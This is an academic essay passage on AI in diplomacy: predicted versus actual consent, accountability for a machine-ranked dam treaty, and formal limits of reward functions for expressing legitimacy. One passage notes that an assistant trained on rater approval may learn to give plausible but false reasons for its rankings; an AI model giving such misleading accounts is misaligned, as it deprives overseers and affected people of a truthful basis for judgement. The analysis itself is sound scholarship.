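A defender of prediction can say that Colombia only had bad polls. Forecasts of individual answers have certainly improved. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, cite a 2024 experiment in which software simulated people from long interviews with 85% accuracy. The 85% is relative to how well the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later, so the people were not perfect predictors of themselves either. Suppose the accuracy rose to 100%. The argument that this would still not be consent goes as follows:

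1. Consent changes what a party owes. Before it, the other side has no right to performance, and afterwards it does.
2. Only an act of the party, or of someone it has authorised, can impose a new obligation on it in this way.
3. A prediction states what the party would do. It is not an act of the party or of anyone the party has authorised.
4. Therefore a prediction of consent, however accurate, is not consent.

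Few people dispute the first premise. The third may seem to depend on what we take an agent to be, but it holds even on a "mechanistic" view, on which an agent takes in information and acts on it. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) contrasts this with a "volitional" view, on which an agent makes decisions in line with its own desires. If the mechanistic view is right, a program that reproduced all of a minister's decisions might seem to have reproduced everything important about her. The third premise would still hold, because even a twin who thinks exactly as the minister does can't sign for her.

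Most of the disagreement is over the second premise. The case of the unconscious patient shows that predicted consent can justify doing something to a person, but not that it can put him under an obligation. Even if the doctor knew that the patient would have promised the hospital his house, the hospital would not own it. Treaty law makes a similar distinction. Article 36 presumes that an outside state assents to a right that a treaty gives it, unless there is some sign that it doesn't, but Article 35 allows no such presumption for a duty.

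Replacing a state's consent with a prediction takes away bargaining power, among other things, even if the prediction is always right. Suppose a state would accept any draft worth more than 4 to it, but could get one worth 6 by holding out. If a program correctly predicts that the state would accept 4.1, and nobody has to ask it, the other side has no reason to offer more. The ability to refuse was therefore worth 1.9 points to the state. A defender could have the program predict the whole negotiation, including the holding out, which would remove the shortfall. But this would not affect the second premise, and a government bound by a simulated negotiation would have good reason to say that it had not agreed to anything.

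### AI representatives authorised in advance

The second premise allows for representatives, since people routinely bind themselves through agents. A state might authorise a program to negotiate within set limits and agree beforehand to honour the result. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed a similar arrangement for citizens, in which personal software agents would vote on legislation for them. Such an arrangement would rest on actual rather than hypothetical consent. Dworkin says that a contract made in advance is a reason to enforce its terms even against a party that misjudged its interests.

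Commercial law already works this way. In 2017 a fault on a Singapore currency exchange, Quoine, led a trading program to sell one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's courts held that the contracts were binding. To decide whether a mistake should undo them, the courts looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software.

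Under treaty law, a program cannot hold full powers, because these must designate "a person or persons". But Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states express consent by any means they agree on, so two governments could perhaps agree that a match between their programs counts. This would be most useful for frequent decisions with small stakes, such as adjusting fishing quotas each week in response to new catch data.

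Revel and Pénigaud object to letting AI-generated judgements of what a public wants bind that public. They illustrate the idea with Multivac, the computer in a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov, which interviews a single voter and then decides who will govern. They argue that legitimacy depends on informed consent to the rules that transfer power, and that everyone must be able to see those rules. A voter knows that her ballot counts once, but she can't know how a language model has weighed her words, and they write that "one cannot commit to something one does not understand". They add that if everyone considered a system superintelligent, their authorisation of it would soon become unconditional, because nobody would feel qualified to overrule it.

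Taken strictly, their principle would rule out too much. Few Colombians read all 297 pages, and no foreign minister understands what goes on in her ambassador's head. But she does understand his mandate: what he may concede, when he has to call home, and how to recall him. A government could understand a program's mandate equally well without understanding the program. The objection is much stronger when the mandate is as open as Multivac's, since then there is little to understand except the machine.

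Even a narrow mandate for a negotiating program is awkward to write. Under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't escape a commitment because its representative ignored a specific restriction unless it told the other side about the restriction beforehand. If the same rule applied to programs, a government that kept its minimum terms secret would be bound even if its program accepted less. If it disclosed them, the other side would know how little it could offer. Requiring ratification afterwards avoids the problem, but then the program only drafts the treaty and doesn't consent to it on the state's behalf.

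The state also has to word the minimum carefully. If it instructs a program to accept any draft better than no deal, the program would reject the draft worth 3 in peacetime but sign it after a winter of bombing, without exceeding its authority. To prevent this, the state would need to set a minimum that doesn't fall when its situation worsens, and to have the mandate lapse if anyone attacks the state.

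## Accountability for a settlement that a machine helped to design

Consent determines whether a treaty binds a state when it signs. If the treaty later goes wrong, somebody has to explain to citizens why their government agreed to it. That duty is accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relation between an actor, which is an official or an organisation, and a forum that may call the actor to account, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

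Consequences need only be possible, so a minister whom parliament questions and then clears has still been held to account. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against officials, often can't punish them but can still get redress for the victims.

### A treaty that fails over grazing land

Suppose the two states in the river valley negotiate a treaty on a shared dam. One of the foreign ministries uses a program that scores thousands of drafts on four aims:

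> score = 0.50 × water + 0.30 × trade + 0.18 × security + 0.02 × grazing

The last term stands for the claim of a small minority of herders, who have used the upper valley as summer pasture for generations. The program shows the minister the five highest-scoring drafts, and she signs the first. Its reservoir will flood the pastures. A draft with a smaller reservoir came eighth, so she never saw it:

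| Draft | Water | Trade | Security | Grazing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 90 | 80 | 70 | 0 | **81.6** |
| Smaller reservoir | 84 | 80 | 70 | 100 | 80.6 |

Two years later the herders blockade the construction site, the work stops, and the neighbouring state withdraws from the treaty. A parliamentary committee summons the minister and asks why the herders' claim counted for so little.

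Several things that resemble accountability could already be in place. The ministry might have published the treaty and the four weights on its website. Bovens regards such transparency as a prerequisite for accountability but not a substitute, because publishing something does not oblige anyone to defend it before a particular forum. The program might also be traceable, meaning that a user can follow each output back to its inputs. Open Knowledge Foundation's *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026) announces a prototype, piloted with the governments of Brazil and Uruguay, whose answers can be traced to the public datasets behind them. In the minister's case, a user could trace the score of 81.6 back to the survey that produced the weights.

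Explainability is the ability to say why a system gave the output it did. This program's ranking is easy to explain. The smaller reservoir ranked lower because grazing had a weight of 2%. But the committee wants to know why 2% was the right weight, and the formula doesn't include a justification for it.

Causal responsibility is also different from accountability. If an earthquake had cracked the dam, it would have caused the failure, but the minister might still have to explain why she agreed to build on a fault line. Working out causes is part of the forum's job. Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, lists this task alongside applying standards to the actor's conduct and being able to sanction it.

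### Who is entitled to ask

Parliament has the right to question the minister, but some of the herders who lost their pastures live across the border. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes two models of who may hold the powerful to account. In the delegation model, officials answer to those who entrusted them with power. In the participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect. The foreign herders have a claim on this minister only under the participation model, where it is as good as that of the herders at home.

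The two models can diverge widely, as they do for the World Bank. Governments created and fund it, so under delegation it should answer to them, above all to its largest contributors, while under participation it should answer to the poor people its projects affect. Grant and Keohane think both models have a place. But while the law in a democracy limits participation by defining who belongs to the public, they point out that participation has no obvious limit in world politics. If being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could demand a seat at OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries.

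A minister who has to defend the dam to her own voters even has a reason to flood the pastures across the border first. The foreign herders would have to rely on weaker mechanisms, such as reputation. Grant and Keohane give the example of Nike, which activists criticised in the late 1990s over its contractors' sweatshops, although the company had not necessarily broken any law.

Ratification isn't enough for accountability either, because it comes too early. Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability, which follows an action, from checks and balances, which stop an action before it happens. For example, the American president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability. Even if both parliaments had approved the dam treaty, the committee would still have questions to ask after the treaty failed.

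### What a log can supply

Software can contribute a great deal to the account. It can record every draft, the source of every score, who set each weight and when, and whether an official overrode the ranking. It can also repeat the decision with one thing changed, which no human adviser can do. If the committee moves one percentage point of weight from water to grazing, the smaller reservoir wins by 80.76 to 80.70. The committee then knows that the outcome depended on a difference between 2% and 3% that nobody had examined.

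An AI model could also answer questions about the log for as long as the committee liked. But some questions are about a person's conduct, such as whether the minister knew that people used those pastures, or whether anyone warned her. The log might show that she opened a briefing note, but only she can say what she made of it, and the committee questions her in public partly to test her answer.

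A program can check conduct against a fixed rule, such as the ministry handbook's requirement that officials consult affected communities within 60 days. To judge that 2% was too little, the committee needs a standard for how much a minority's livelihood should count. Grant and Keohane hold that accountability requires both sides to accept that the standard is legitimate and that the forum has the right to apply it. The committee and the minister may disagree about the number, but they can agree that she owed the herders some consideration and that parliament may question her about it.

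Software contributes least to the part of accountability that involves consequences. Parliament can force the minister to resign and make the ministry stop using the program. Withdrawing a bad program is sensible, like withdrawing a faulty drug, but whoever chose the weights loses nothing by it. Sanctions also work in advance, since officials who expect to answer for their decisions tend to take more care over them, but the threat of deletion does not make a scoring formula rank drafts more carefully.

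### Training a system to be accountable

A developer could try to build accountability into an AI assistant by having human raters give it higher marks when it cites its sources, admits mistakes and explains its rankings patiently. If those marks supply its reward function, the objective it is trained to maximise, the assistant will learn to behave this way more often.

Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is roughly an actor's willingness to behave openly and fairly. The mechanism is an arrangement in which a forum can hold the actor to account, willing or not. Training can at best produce the virtue. The assistant might explain clearly and graciously to the herders why they lost their pastures, but this would give them no right to summon anyone, and nothing would happen if they rejected the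 explanation.

The explanation might also be wrong. Raters reward explanations that sound right to them, so the assistant could learn to give a plausible reason for the 2%, such as the small number of herders, when the real reason was the wording of a survey.

The assistant gets lower marks in training for evasive answers, which could be seen as a consequence, but Bovens treats incentives like these as control, which is broader than accountability. Orders and incentives can direct what an actor does without requiring it to justify itself to a forum. The raters also work for the developer, so neither the herders nor parliament has any part in the marking.

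Even the virtue of accountability is hard to specify. Bovens recalls a dispute between two political scientists, Herman Finer and Carl Friedrich, about what makes a civil servant responsible. Finer thought responsibility meant obeying the government of the day, while Friedrich thought it meant responding to widely felt needs. An assistant trained on Finer's view would rank the drafts as the minister asked, whereas one trained on Friedrich's would interrupt to tell her about the herders. A developer who rewards "being accountable" has to choose between these views, and a ministry that buys the assistant may never learn which the developer chose.

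### Four truthful answers

The committee calls everyone who had a hand in the ranking. Each of them tells the truth:

| Witness | Answer | Who can question them | Worst likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | None of the five drafts she saw kept the pastures | Parliament | Resignation |
| Adviser | The ministry's template has room for five drafts, so he passed on five | The minister, and in some countries parliament | Discipline |
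| Vendor | The ministry supplied the weights, and the program applied them correctly | The ministry, under its contract, or a court | Loss of the contract |
| Expert scorers | The survey asked what mattered to the government, and they estimated that grazing mattered very little to it | Almost nobody | Some loss of reputation |

None of these answers explains why six points of water were worth more than the pastures, because nobody had decided that they were. The scorers forecast what the government cared about. The program used their forecast as if it were a statement of what the government ought to care about, and the minister took the resulting ranking as advice that somebody had thought through.

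Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Large organisations had it long before they had computers, since many people work on a policy and those who shaped it have often left by the time it fails. He describes four ways for a forum to deal with it: hold the organisation liable as a whole, make the person at the top answer for everyone, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each person on their own contribution. Judging individual contributions is the fairest, but here it would spread the blame so thinly that nobody would answer for much. Making the minister answer for everyone gives parliament a person it can remove. That may be hard on her, but she accepted it when she took the job, and it gives her a strong reason to ask about the weights next time.

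A ministry could make accountability both fair and effective by having the minister approve the weights before anyone runs the program. She would then have seen the 2% weight given to grazing, and the committee could ask her about a decision she had made herself.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who controlled very little. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that buckles in a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

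One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, in which part of the reactor core melted. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and had chosen to keep the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it primarily on human error.

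In the dam case, the adviser is the most likely crumple zone. He pressed the button, passed the five drafts on, and did not use the program's override. But his screen showed total scores, much as the control room showed the wrong tank, and he could not see from it that the eighth draft would have saved the pastures while scoring one point lower. The minister's position is different because she had the authority to demand other drafts, but the difference would be small if her officials gave her the list ten minutes before the signing ceremony.

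A log can make a cautious adviser more likely to accept the program's ranking even when he doubts it. If he overrides the ranking, he is named in the log, and if the treaty then fails, anyone who reads it can see that he went against the program. If he follows the ranking, he shares the blame with the software and the experts. Requiring a short written reason for accepting a ranking, as well as for overriding it, would reduce this imbalance.

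### Why negotiators need closed doors

So far the committee has been able to read the log, but governments have good reasons to keep such a log secret. Disclosing it during the talks could reveal how much the state values water compared with trade, and perhaps its minimum terms.

Publicity also changes how negotiators behave. *Open-door or closed-door?* notes that, amid calls for international organisations to be more open, scholars had paid less attention to whether public bargaining might do harm. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models one such harm. Citizens cannot observe their negotiator's skill directly, so they judge it by what they see. If they can watch the bargaining, a weak negotiator has a reason to bargain more aggressively to look skilled, which makes delay or breakdown more likely. He has less to gain from posturing if they see only the result.

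The best evidence on how officials react to publicity comes from central banking. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and its members believed that staff erased the tapes. In October 1993 they learned that transcripts of all the tapes existed. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish new ones after a five-year delay. LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) recounts that the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would make the meetings "nearly unproductive".

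Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to compare what members said before and after the change. Meetings became more scripted and less interactive, as Greenspan had feared, and members used more numbers. To separate the effect of publicity from changes in the economy, the researchers compared new members with experienced ones, assuming that newcomers have more reputation to build. In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, the newcomers covered more topics and cited more figures. In the more spontaneous debate on strategy, they interrupted and dissented less. But they had more influence than before on the topics their colleagues raised, which suggests that better preparation mattered at least as much as the loss of candour.

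Diplomats probably have more to lose from publicity than central bankers. The committee's members are all trying to set the right interest rate for one country, and no opponent will use the transcript against them in the next round of negotiations.

### Releasing the record later

Delayed publication is the obvious compromise between confidentiality and accountability. *Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism* (Cafiero, Cointet and Mallard, 2025) proposes that international bodies keep live talks confidential and publish the record within 6 to 12 months after they end. The record would include agendas, non-sensitive minutes and every version of the draft with the changes marked. Each document would carry a date, a source and links to the versions before and after it. Officials could withhold material for longer only for a specific security reason that someone else can review,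 and they would have to log that the material exists and why they withheld it.

The public currently sees the final text of a UN Security Council resolution and the names of its sponsors, but no official sequence of drafts. Under this scheme, a historian could find the draft that first omitted a clause on civilians. Cafiero and colleagues also want any AI system that helps with drafting to keep its prompts, outputs and audit logs, which would be the most valuable documents in the dam case.

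They answer three objections. The first is that publicity will silence negotiators. They reply that nothing is published while talks are under way, and that officials can redact sensitive passages. The second is that digital tools trained on the records could help someone manipulate negotiators or the public, so they call for independent testing and a ban on optimising persuasion aimed at identifiable people. The third is that openness could favour rich states with large archives and widely spoken languages, so they want funding for translation and for small states to help curate the records.

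The reply about silence is the weakest of the three. The Federal Reserve's members changed how they spoke when publication was five years away, so a delay of 6 to 12 months would probably have a larger effect. Some negotiations also never really end. The two states in the valley will meet every year to set water levels, so last year's log would still be useful to the other side. Officials who expect publication can also discuss sensitive matters by telephone, or put their awkward questions to an AI system that the ministry doesn't log.

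The proposal also achieves only part of what its title describes. On Bovens's definition, publishing drafts provides transparency, but accountability also requires a forum to use them. Timing is another problem, because a parliament that votes on ratification in March can't use a log published in December. A small parliamentary committee, bound to secrecy, could read the full log before the vote and question the minister in private, with wider publication to follow. Many democracies already oversee their intelligence services in roughly this way. The herders would have to trust the committee to ask about them, which is a real drawback, but the committee could at least prevent the minister from claiming that nobody had told her.

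### Whether machine advice could be easier to question

Defenders of these tools can argue that using them would make diplomacy more accountable than it has ever been. Suppose the same treaty were made without a program. The minister consults two trusted advisers over dinner, they agree that the herders will cope, and she signs. When the committee asks about the pastures, she says that she weighed all the interests carefully, and she may believe it. But there is no record of how much weight she gave the herders, and nobody can test whether giving them slightly more would have changed the treaty.

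This argument is strong. The figure of 2% is embarrassing because it was recorded, whereas a minister using private judgement could have given the herders no weight at all and left no record of it. The herders are better off with a minister who has a log than with one who does not, provided that the minister still has to answer for the decision. This is compatible with Balakrishnan's rule that nobody can delegate accountability, since the rule covers who answers for a decision and does not restrict what help they had in making it.

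The advantage is smaller with a large language model. The formula for the dam has a visible weight on grazing, but a model that reads ten thousand pages and recommends a draft has no single number to inspect. The committee could still run the model with and without the herders' petition and see whether the recommendation changed. It could not do this with a human adviser, although the test would not reveal the model's reasons.

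A log can also mislead by what it omits. If the minister signed because an ally telephoned and asked her to, the log will contain a tidy explanation that had nothing to do with her decision. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using AI syntheses of public opinion to rationalise political outcomes after the fact, and a minister can misuse a ranking in the same way. If she already wants the large reservoir, she can adjust the weights and run the program a dozen times until that option ranks first. If the ministry keeps only the final run, her choice will look like the program's advice, and the committee would need the other eleven runs to show otherwise.

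## What a single numerical objective can and cannot express

Parliament could question the minister about the herders' pastures because the program gave their claim a weight, though only 2%. None of the scoring programs described so far has a weight for legitimacy. Perhaps nobody has tried hard enough to write one, or perhaps no score could represent legitimacy. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied which preferences a single number can express, and their results partly answer whether such a score is possible.

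### The same text, signed twice

A tool that scores only the text of a treaty cannot take account of how the parties came to sign it. If x is the text and f is any such scoring function, then:

> if x₁ = x₂, then f(x₁) = f(x₂)

A treaty signed freely and an identical one signed under threat get the same score. A larger model or better training data would not change this, because the input does not include whether a treaty was signed under threat.

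Robert Nozick drew a similar contrast about property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). An end-state principle judges a distribution of goods by its pattern, such as how equal it is. A historical principle judges the distribution by how it came about. Nozick pointed out that nobody decides whether a prisoner's small share of goods is fair without asking what he did to end up in prison. Locke's account of legitimacy is historical in this sense, and so are the accounts that rely on democratic procedure. A tool that reads only the text therefore cannot apply any of these accounts.

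### Scoring the history as well

If the tool scores the negotiating record together with the text, a freely signed treaty and a coerced one are different inputs even if their wording is identical, so a function can give the first 80 and the second 0. This is easy enough for a tool that ranks finished drafts, since a designer can write a rule that any treaty signed under an unlawful threat scores 0.

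It is harder for a system that negotiates step by step, such as one that two governments have authorised to adjust fishing quotas every week. Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, and it learns to make the total as large as possible:

> total = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s is the state, a is the action, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward is usually Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. Developers prefer this because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes a reward that depends on the whole history hard to learn from.

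A Markov reward can fail on a very simple standard of fairness. Suppose a mediator chairs two rounds of talks, and in each round she picks either P's draft or Q's draft as the working text. She should use each side's draft once, in either order. Let p₁ and q₁ be the rewards for using P's and Q's drafts in the first round, and p₂ and q₂ the rewards in the second. Then:

> fair sequences: p₁ + q₂ and q₁ + p₂
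>
> unfair sequences: p₁ + p₂ and q₁ + q₂

The totals for the two fair sequences add up to p₁ + q₁ + p₂ + q₂, and so do the totals for the two unfair sequences. The designer therefore cannot pick numbers that make both fair sequences score higher than both unfair ones.

This is a diplomatic version of an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, and a ranking of the sequences of events that behaviours lead to. The paper proves that, for each of the three, some tasks have no Markov reward in some environments. Another of its examples is the instruction to keep moving in one direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. When Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small artificial environments, nearly every setting they tried included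 some tasks with no suitable reward, and the proportion rose as the acceptable behaviours became more different from one another.

The mediator's problem disappears if the state in the second round includes whose draft she used in the first. A designer can treat threats the same way, with a marker that switches on when someone makes an unlawful threat and stays on. In principle, then, the reward can depend on history, but the designer has to know in advance which facts to record. A fact that nobody thought to record, like the herders' use of the pastures, cannot affect the reward.

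### What a goal must be like for a reward to express it

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed what is now called the reward hypothesis: that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, and over gambles between histories. The preferences have to satisfy five axioms:

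| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | If A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C |
| Continuity | If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
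| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on rational choice in the 1940s. Together they guarantee a utility function u, which gives every history a number such that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher expected utility. As Bowling and colleagues point out, this is already enough to produce a reward. The designer pays the system for each step according to how much that step changes the utility of the history so far:

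> reward for step t after history h = u(h, then t) − u(h)

The rewards given during the talks add up to the utility of the whole history. A reward can therefore exactly express the preferences of a person who cares about how treaties come about, provided those preferences satisfy the first four axioms. But computing that reward may require a complete memory of the talks.

The fifth axiom is what makes a Markov reward possible, and a concern with coercion can easily break it. Suppose that signing a treaty is worth 10 and walking away is worth 4. If the talks open with an ultimatum, someone who objects to coerced treaties might value signing at 0 and still value walking away at 4. The axiom requires that:

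> u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

The ultimatum changes the difference from 6 to −4, so γ(t) would have to be −⅔. The axiom does not allow this, because it lets an opening step shrink a preference but not reverse it. As with the mediator, the remedy is for the system's description of events to distinguish "signing under threat" from "signing". The comparison after the ultimatum is then between different options, so the axiom no longer applies to it.

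A single numerical objective also requires completeness, meaning that any two outcomes can be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that a reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. If peace and consent are such values, no reward can represent both faithfully.

### Rewriting moral rules as rankings of outcomes

Moral philosophers disagree about whether every moral view can be rewritten as a form of consequentialism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome. This rewriting, called consequentialising, usually counts the act itself as part of its outcome. A ban on coercing one's neighbours then becomes a ranking that places outcomes containing coercion below the others. If this worked for every moral view, it would work for every theory of legitimacy, and an objective function could represent any of them.

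Campbell Brown, in "Consequentialize This" (2011), argued that not every moral view can be restated as a form of consequentialism. He took consequentialism to mean that a single ranking of outcomes applies to everybody, and that an act is right when no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. He identified three features that any such theory must have and described moral views that lack them.

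An agent-neutral objective ranks outcomes the same way for everyone, so it can conflict with a rule about what each person may do. Suppose a mediator could stop two governments from coercing their neighbours into treaties, but only by coercing a third government herself. A ban on coercion forbids this, but a ranking by the number of coerced treaties favours it, since one is fewer than two. She could instead rank her own coercion as worse than other people's, but each government would then need a different ranking that treats its own coercion as worst. Some philosophers accept rankings that vary from person to person. A tool that serves a single ministry could use such a ranking, but a tool shared by both sides could not, because it would need one ranking for both.

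Brown's second condition is that there are no moral dilemmas. Someone might believe that the Czechoslovak government of 1938 would have wronged the people of the Sudetenland by giving them up and wronged all its citizens by letting Germany invade. A ranking of the two options cannot express the belief that both are wrong, because at least one must come top, and any option that comes top is permitted.

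His third condition, which he called dominance, requires roughly that verdicts in different situations fit together as if they came from one ranking. An envoy who always takes the second most favourable terms on offer, to show restraint, would violate it. If she is offered A and B, and A is better for her side, she takes B. If the other side then adds C, which is better still, she takes A. No single ranking of the three gives both choices.

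A defender can rescue any of these views by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that "A, chosen when C was available" is a different outcome from "A". But with enough detail, no outcome appears in more than one situation, and a ranking can reproduce any list of verdicts. The designer would then have to decide each case before assigning the numbers, which would be a reasonable record of those decisions about legitimacy but wouldn't help the designer make them.

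### What would have happened after a refusal

Even a complete record of a negotiation may not show whether a state was free to refuse. Suppose a small state lets a large neighbour open a naval base on its coast. The neighbour asked politely, and nobody made a threat. If the small state had refused, the neighbour might have accepted the decision, or it might have cut off the state's gas in January. The state was free to refuse only in the first case, but because it agreed, the record is the same in both, and so is any score calculated from it.

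Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them, and that one party dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does. In his standard example, a slave with a kind master may live undisturbed for years but is still not free. Similarly, a small state that can rely only on the goodwill of its neighbour's president is dominated, because the goodwill could end at the next election.

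Freedom to refuse and non-domination are modal properties, meaning they depend on what could or would have happened, not only on what did. Skalse and Abate (2024) describe their paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, as the first systematic treatment of modal tasks in reinforcement learning. One of their examples is the instruction that a system should always be *able* to return to where it started, whether or not it ever does.

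They define a modal reward by adding an input. An ordinary reward R(s, a) depends on the state and the action. A modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) also depends on τ, the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. For the naval base, τ would include the neighbour's response to a refusal. A modal reward is "vacuous" if some ordinary reward would rank all policies (ways of behaving) in the same order as it does, whatever τ happened to be. Skalse and Abate then prove two things:

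For any one τ, some ordinary reward ranks all policies as the modal reward does, but no single ordinary reward does this for every τ unless the modal reward is vacuous.

The proof takes only a couple of lines. For the first part, the designer inserts the known τ into the modal reward, and the second part follows directly from the definition of "vacuous". The theorem shows little by itself, and the more important question is why anyone should want a single reward that works for every τ. Skalse and Abate argue that without one, the designer has to work out by hand which states allow a return. This requires detailed knowledge of the environment, but much of the point of reinforcement learning is to set tasks in environments that nobody has mapped. Their argument is very persuasive in diplomacy. Analysts disagree about how a neighbour would react to a refusal, and if they knew that the neighbour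 would cut off the gas, they could give the agreement a low score without any theory of modal rewards.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is a single number, is Markov, and ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward must also correctly rank the mediocre policies that training does find.

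The power to coerce leaves observable evidence, such as mapped pipelines, garrisons visible from space and public alliance treaties. A designer could include these facts in the AI's state representation and let an ordinary reward take account of them. We think a ministry should do so, but the facts are only proxies for the power to coerce. Two countries may depend equally on a neighbour's gas, while only one has a contract that an independent court would enforce.

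Researchers also disagree about what a goal is. Abel and colleagues show that no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a situation that never arises. For example, a neighbour that would punish a refusal and a neighbour that would accept one behave identically as long as the small state keeps agreeing. Bowling and colleagues do not see this as a defect of rewards, because they define a goal as a preference about histories, and the two histories are the same. On Pettit's account, however, the first neighbour dominates the small state and the second leaves it free.

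### Letting the score depend on the alternatives

The most direct way around the theorem is to give the reward some information about what is possible. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the reward can depend on how well the system could do at some other task, starting from where it is now. One of their formulas, adapted to a treaty, would be:

> reward for signing = satisfaction × tanh(V)

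V is the best result the state could expect if it refused to sign, on a scale where 0 is a disastrous outcome, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as V grows. If a draft is worth 8 to a state and V is 2, the reward for signing is 8 × tanh(2), or about 7.7. If a neighbour's bombing reduces V to 0.1, the reward falls to about 0.8. Under the Nash product, by contrast, bombing the weaker state in the earlier example eventually made the harsh draft the recommended one.

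Skalse and Abate did not build or test their method. It would learn V alongside the main task by repeatedly trying the alternatives, but a small state cannot keep refusing its neighbour to find out what usually happens. The method could use a simulation instead, but the neighbour's reaction would then be a modeller's guess. The formula also does not distinguish between causes of a low V. A drought can lower V as much as bombing can, so the formula would penalise a generous treaty with a state that happened to be in trouble.

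### A 0.5% risk of an illegitimate treaty

Many people would say that legitimacy should take priority over satisfaction. A designer might try to achieve this with a very large penalty, say 1,000 points for an illegitimate treaty. Suppose a change to a draft adds 5 points of satisfaction but has a probability p of making the treaty illegitimate, perhaps because one signatory may have hidden a bribe. The expected gain is:

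> 5 − 1,000p

This is positive whenever p is below 0.5%, so the program recommends the change. A ministry that followed the program through 200 treaties, each with a risk of 0.4%, would have a 55% chance of signing at least one illegitimate treaty. Raising the penalty to a million points reduces the acceptable risk to 0.0005%, but with any finite penalty, the program would still accept a small enough risk to gain 5 points.

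Strict priority means that no gain in satisfaction justifies any increase in the risk of an illegitimate treaty. This rule breaks the continuity axiom. Let A be a legitimate treaty worth 85, B a legitimate treaty worth 80, and C an illegitimate one. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But under strict priority, a gamble with any chance of C is worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B. No gamble is exactly as good as B, so no utility function can represent strict priority. Giving C a value of minus infinity doesn't help, because every gamble that includes C would then score minus infinity, whether the risk was 1% or 99%.

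The difficulty arises only under uncertainty. If drafts score between 0 and 100 and it is certain which ones a parliament has ratified, deducting 101 points from each unratified draft always puts the ratified drafts first. Coercion and fraud are different because a program can usually only estimate how likely they are.

An ordered objective gives strict priority by using two numbers. The program minimises the risk of illegitimacy and uses satisfaction only to break ties. This is coherent. As Bowling and colleagues note, Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that dropping the continuity axiom leads to utilities made up of several numbers. But estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so satisfaction would hardly ever matter. A draft that scores 20 for satisfaction with a risk of 1.000% would beat one that scores 95 with a risk of 1.001%.

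A constraint avoids this by setting a limit, such as a risk of no more than 1%, and maximising satisfaction among the drafts that meet it. It can break the independence axiom as well as continuity. Bowling and colleagues prove this with an abstract example, and a diplomatic one would look like this, where C is a safe draft worth 50:

| Option | Risk | Expected satisfaction | Meets the 1% limit? |
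|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 70 | Yes |
| B | 2% | 90 | No |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.45% | 60 | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 1% | 70 | Yes |

The program prefers A to B, but it prefers a coin toss involving B to the same coin toss involving A. This could matter if a ministry applied the 1% limit to the average risk of all its treaties in a year, because a border treaty that was certainly illegitimate would pass alongside 99 harmless fisheries agreements. The ministry should apply the limit to each treaty separately.

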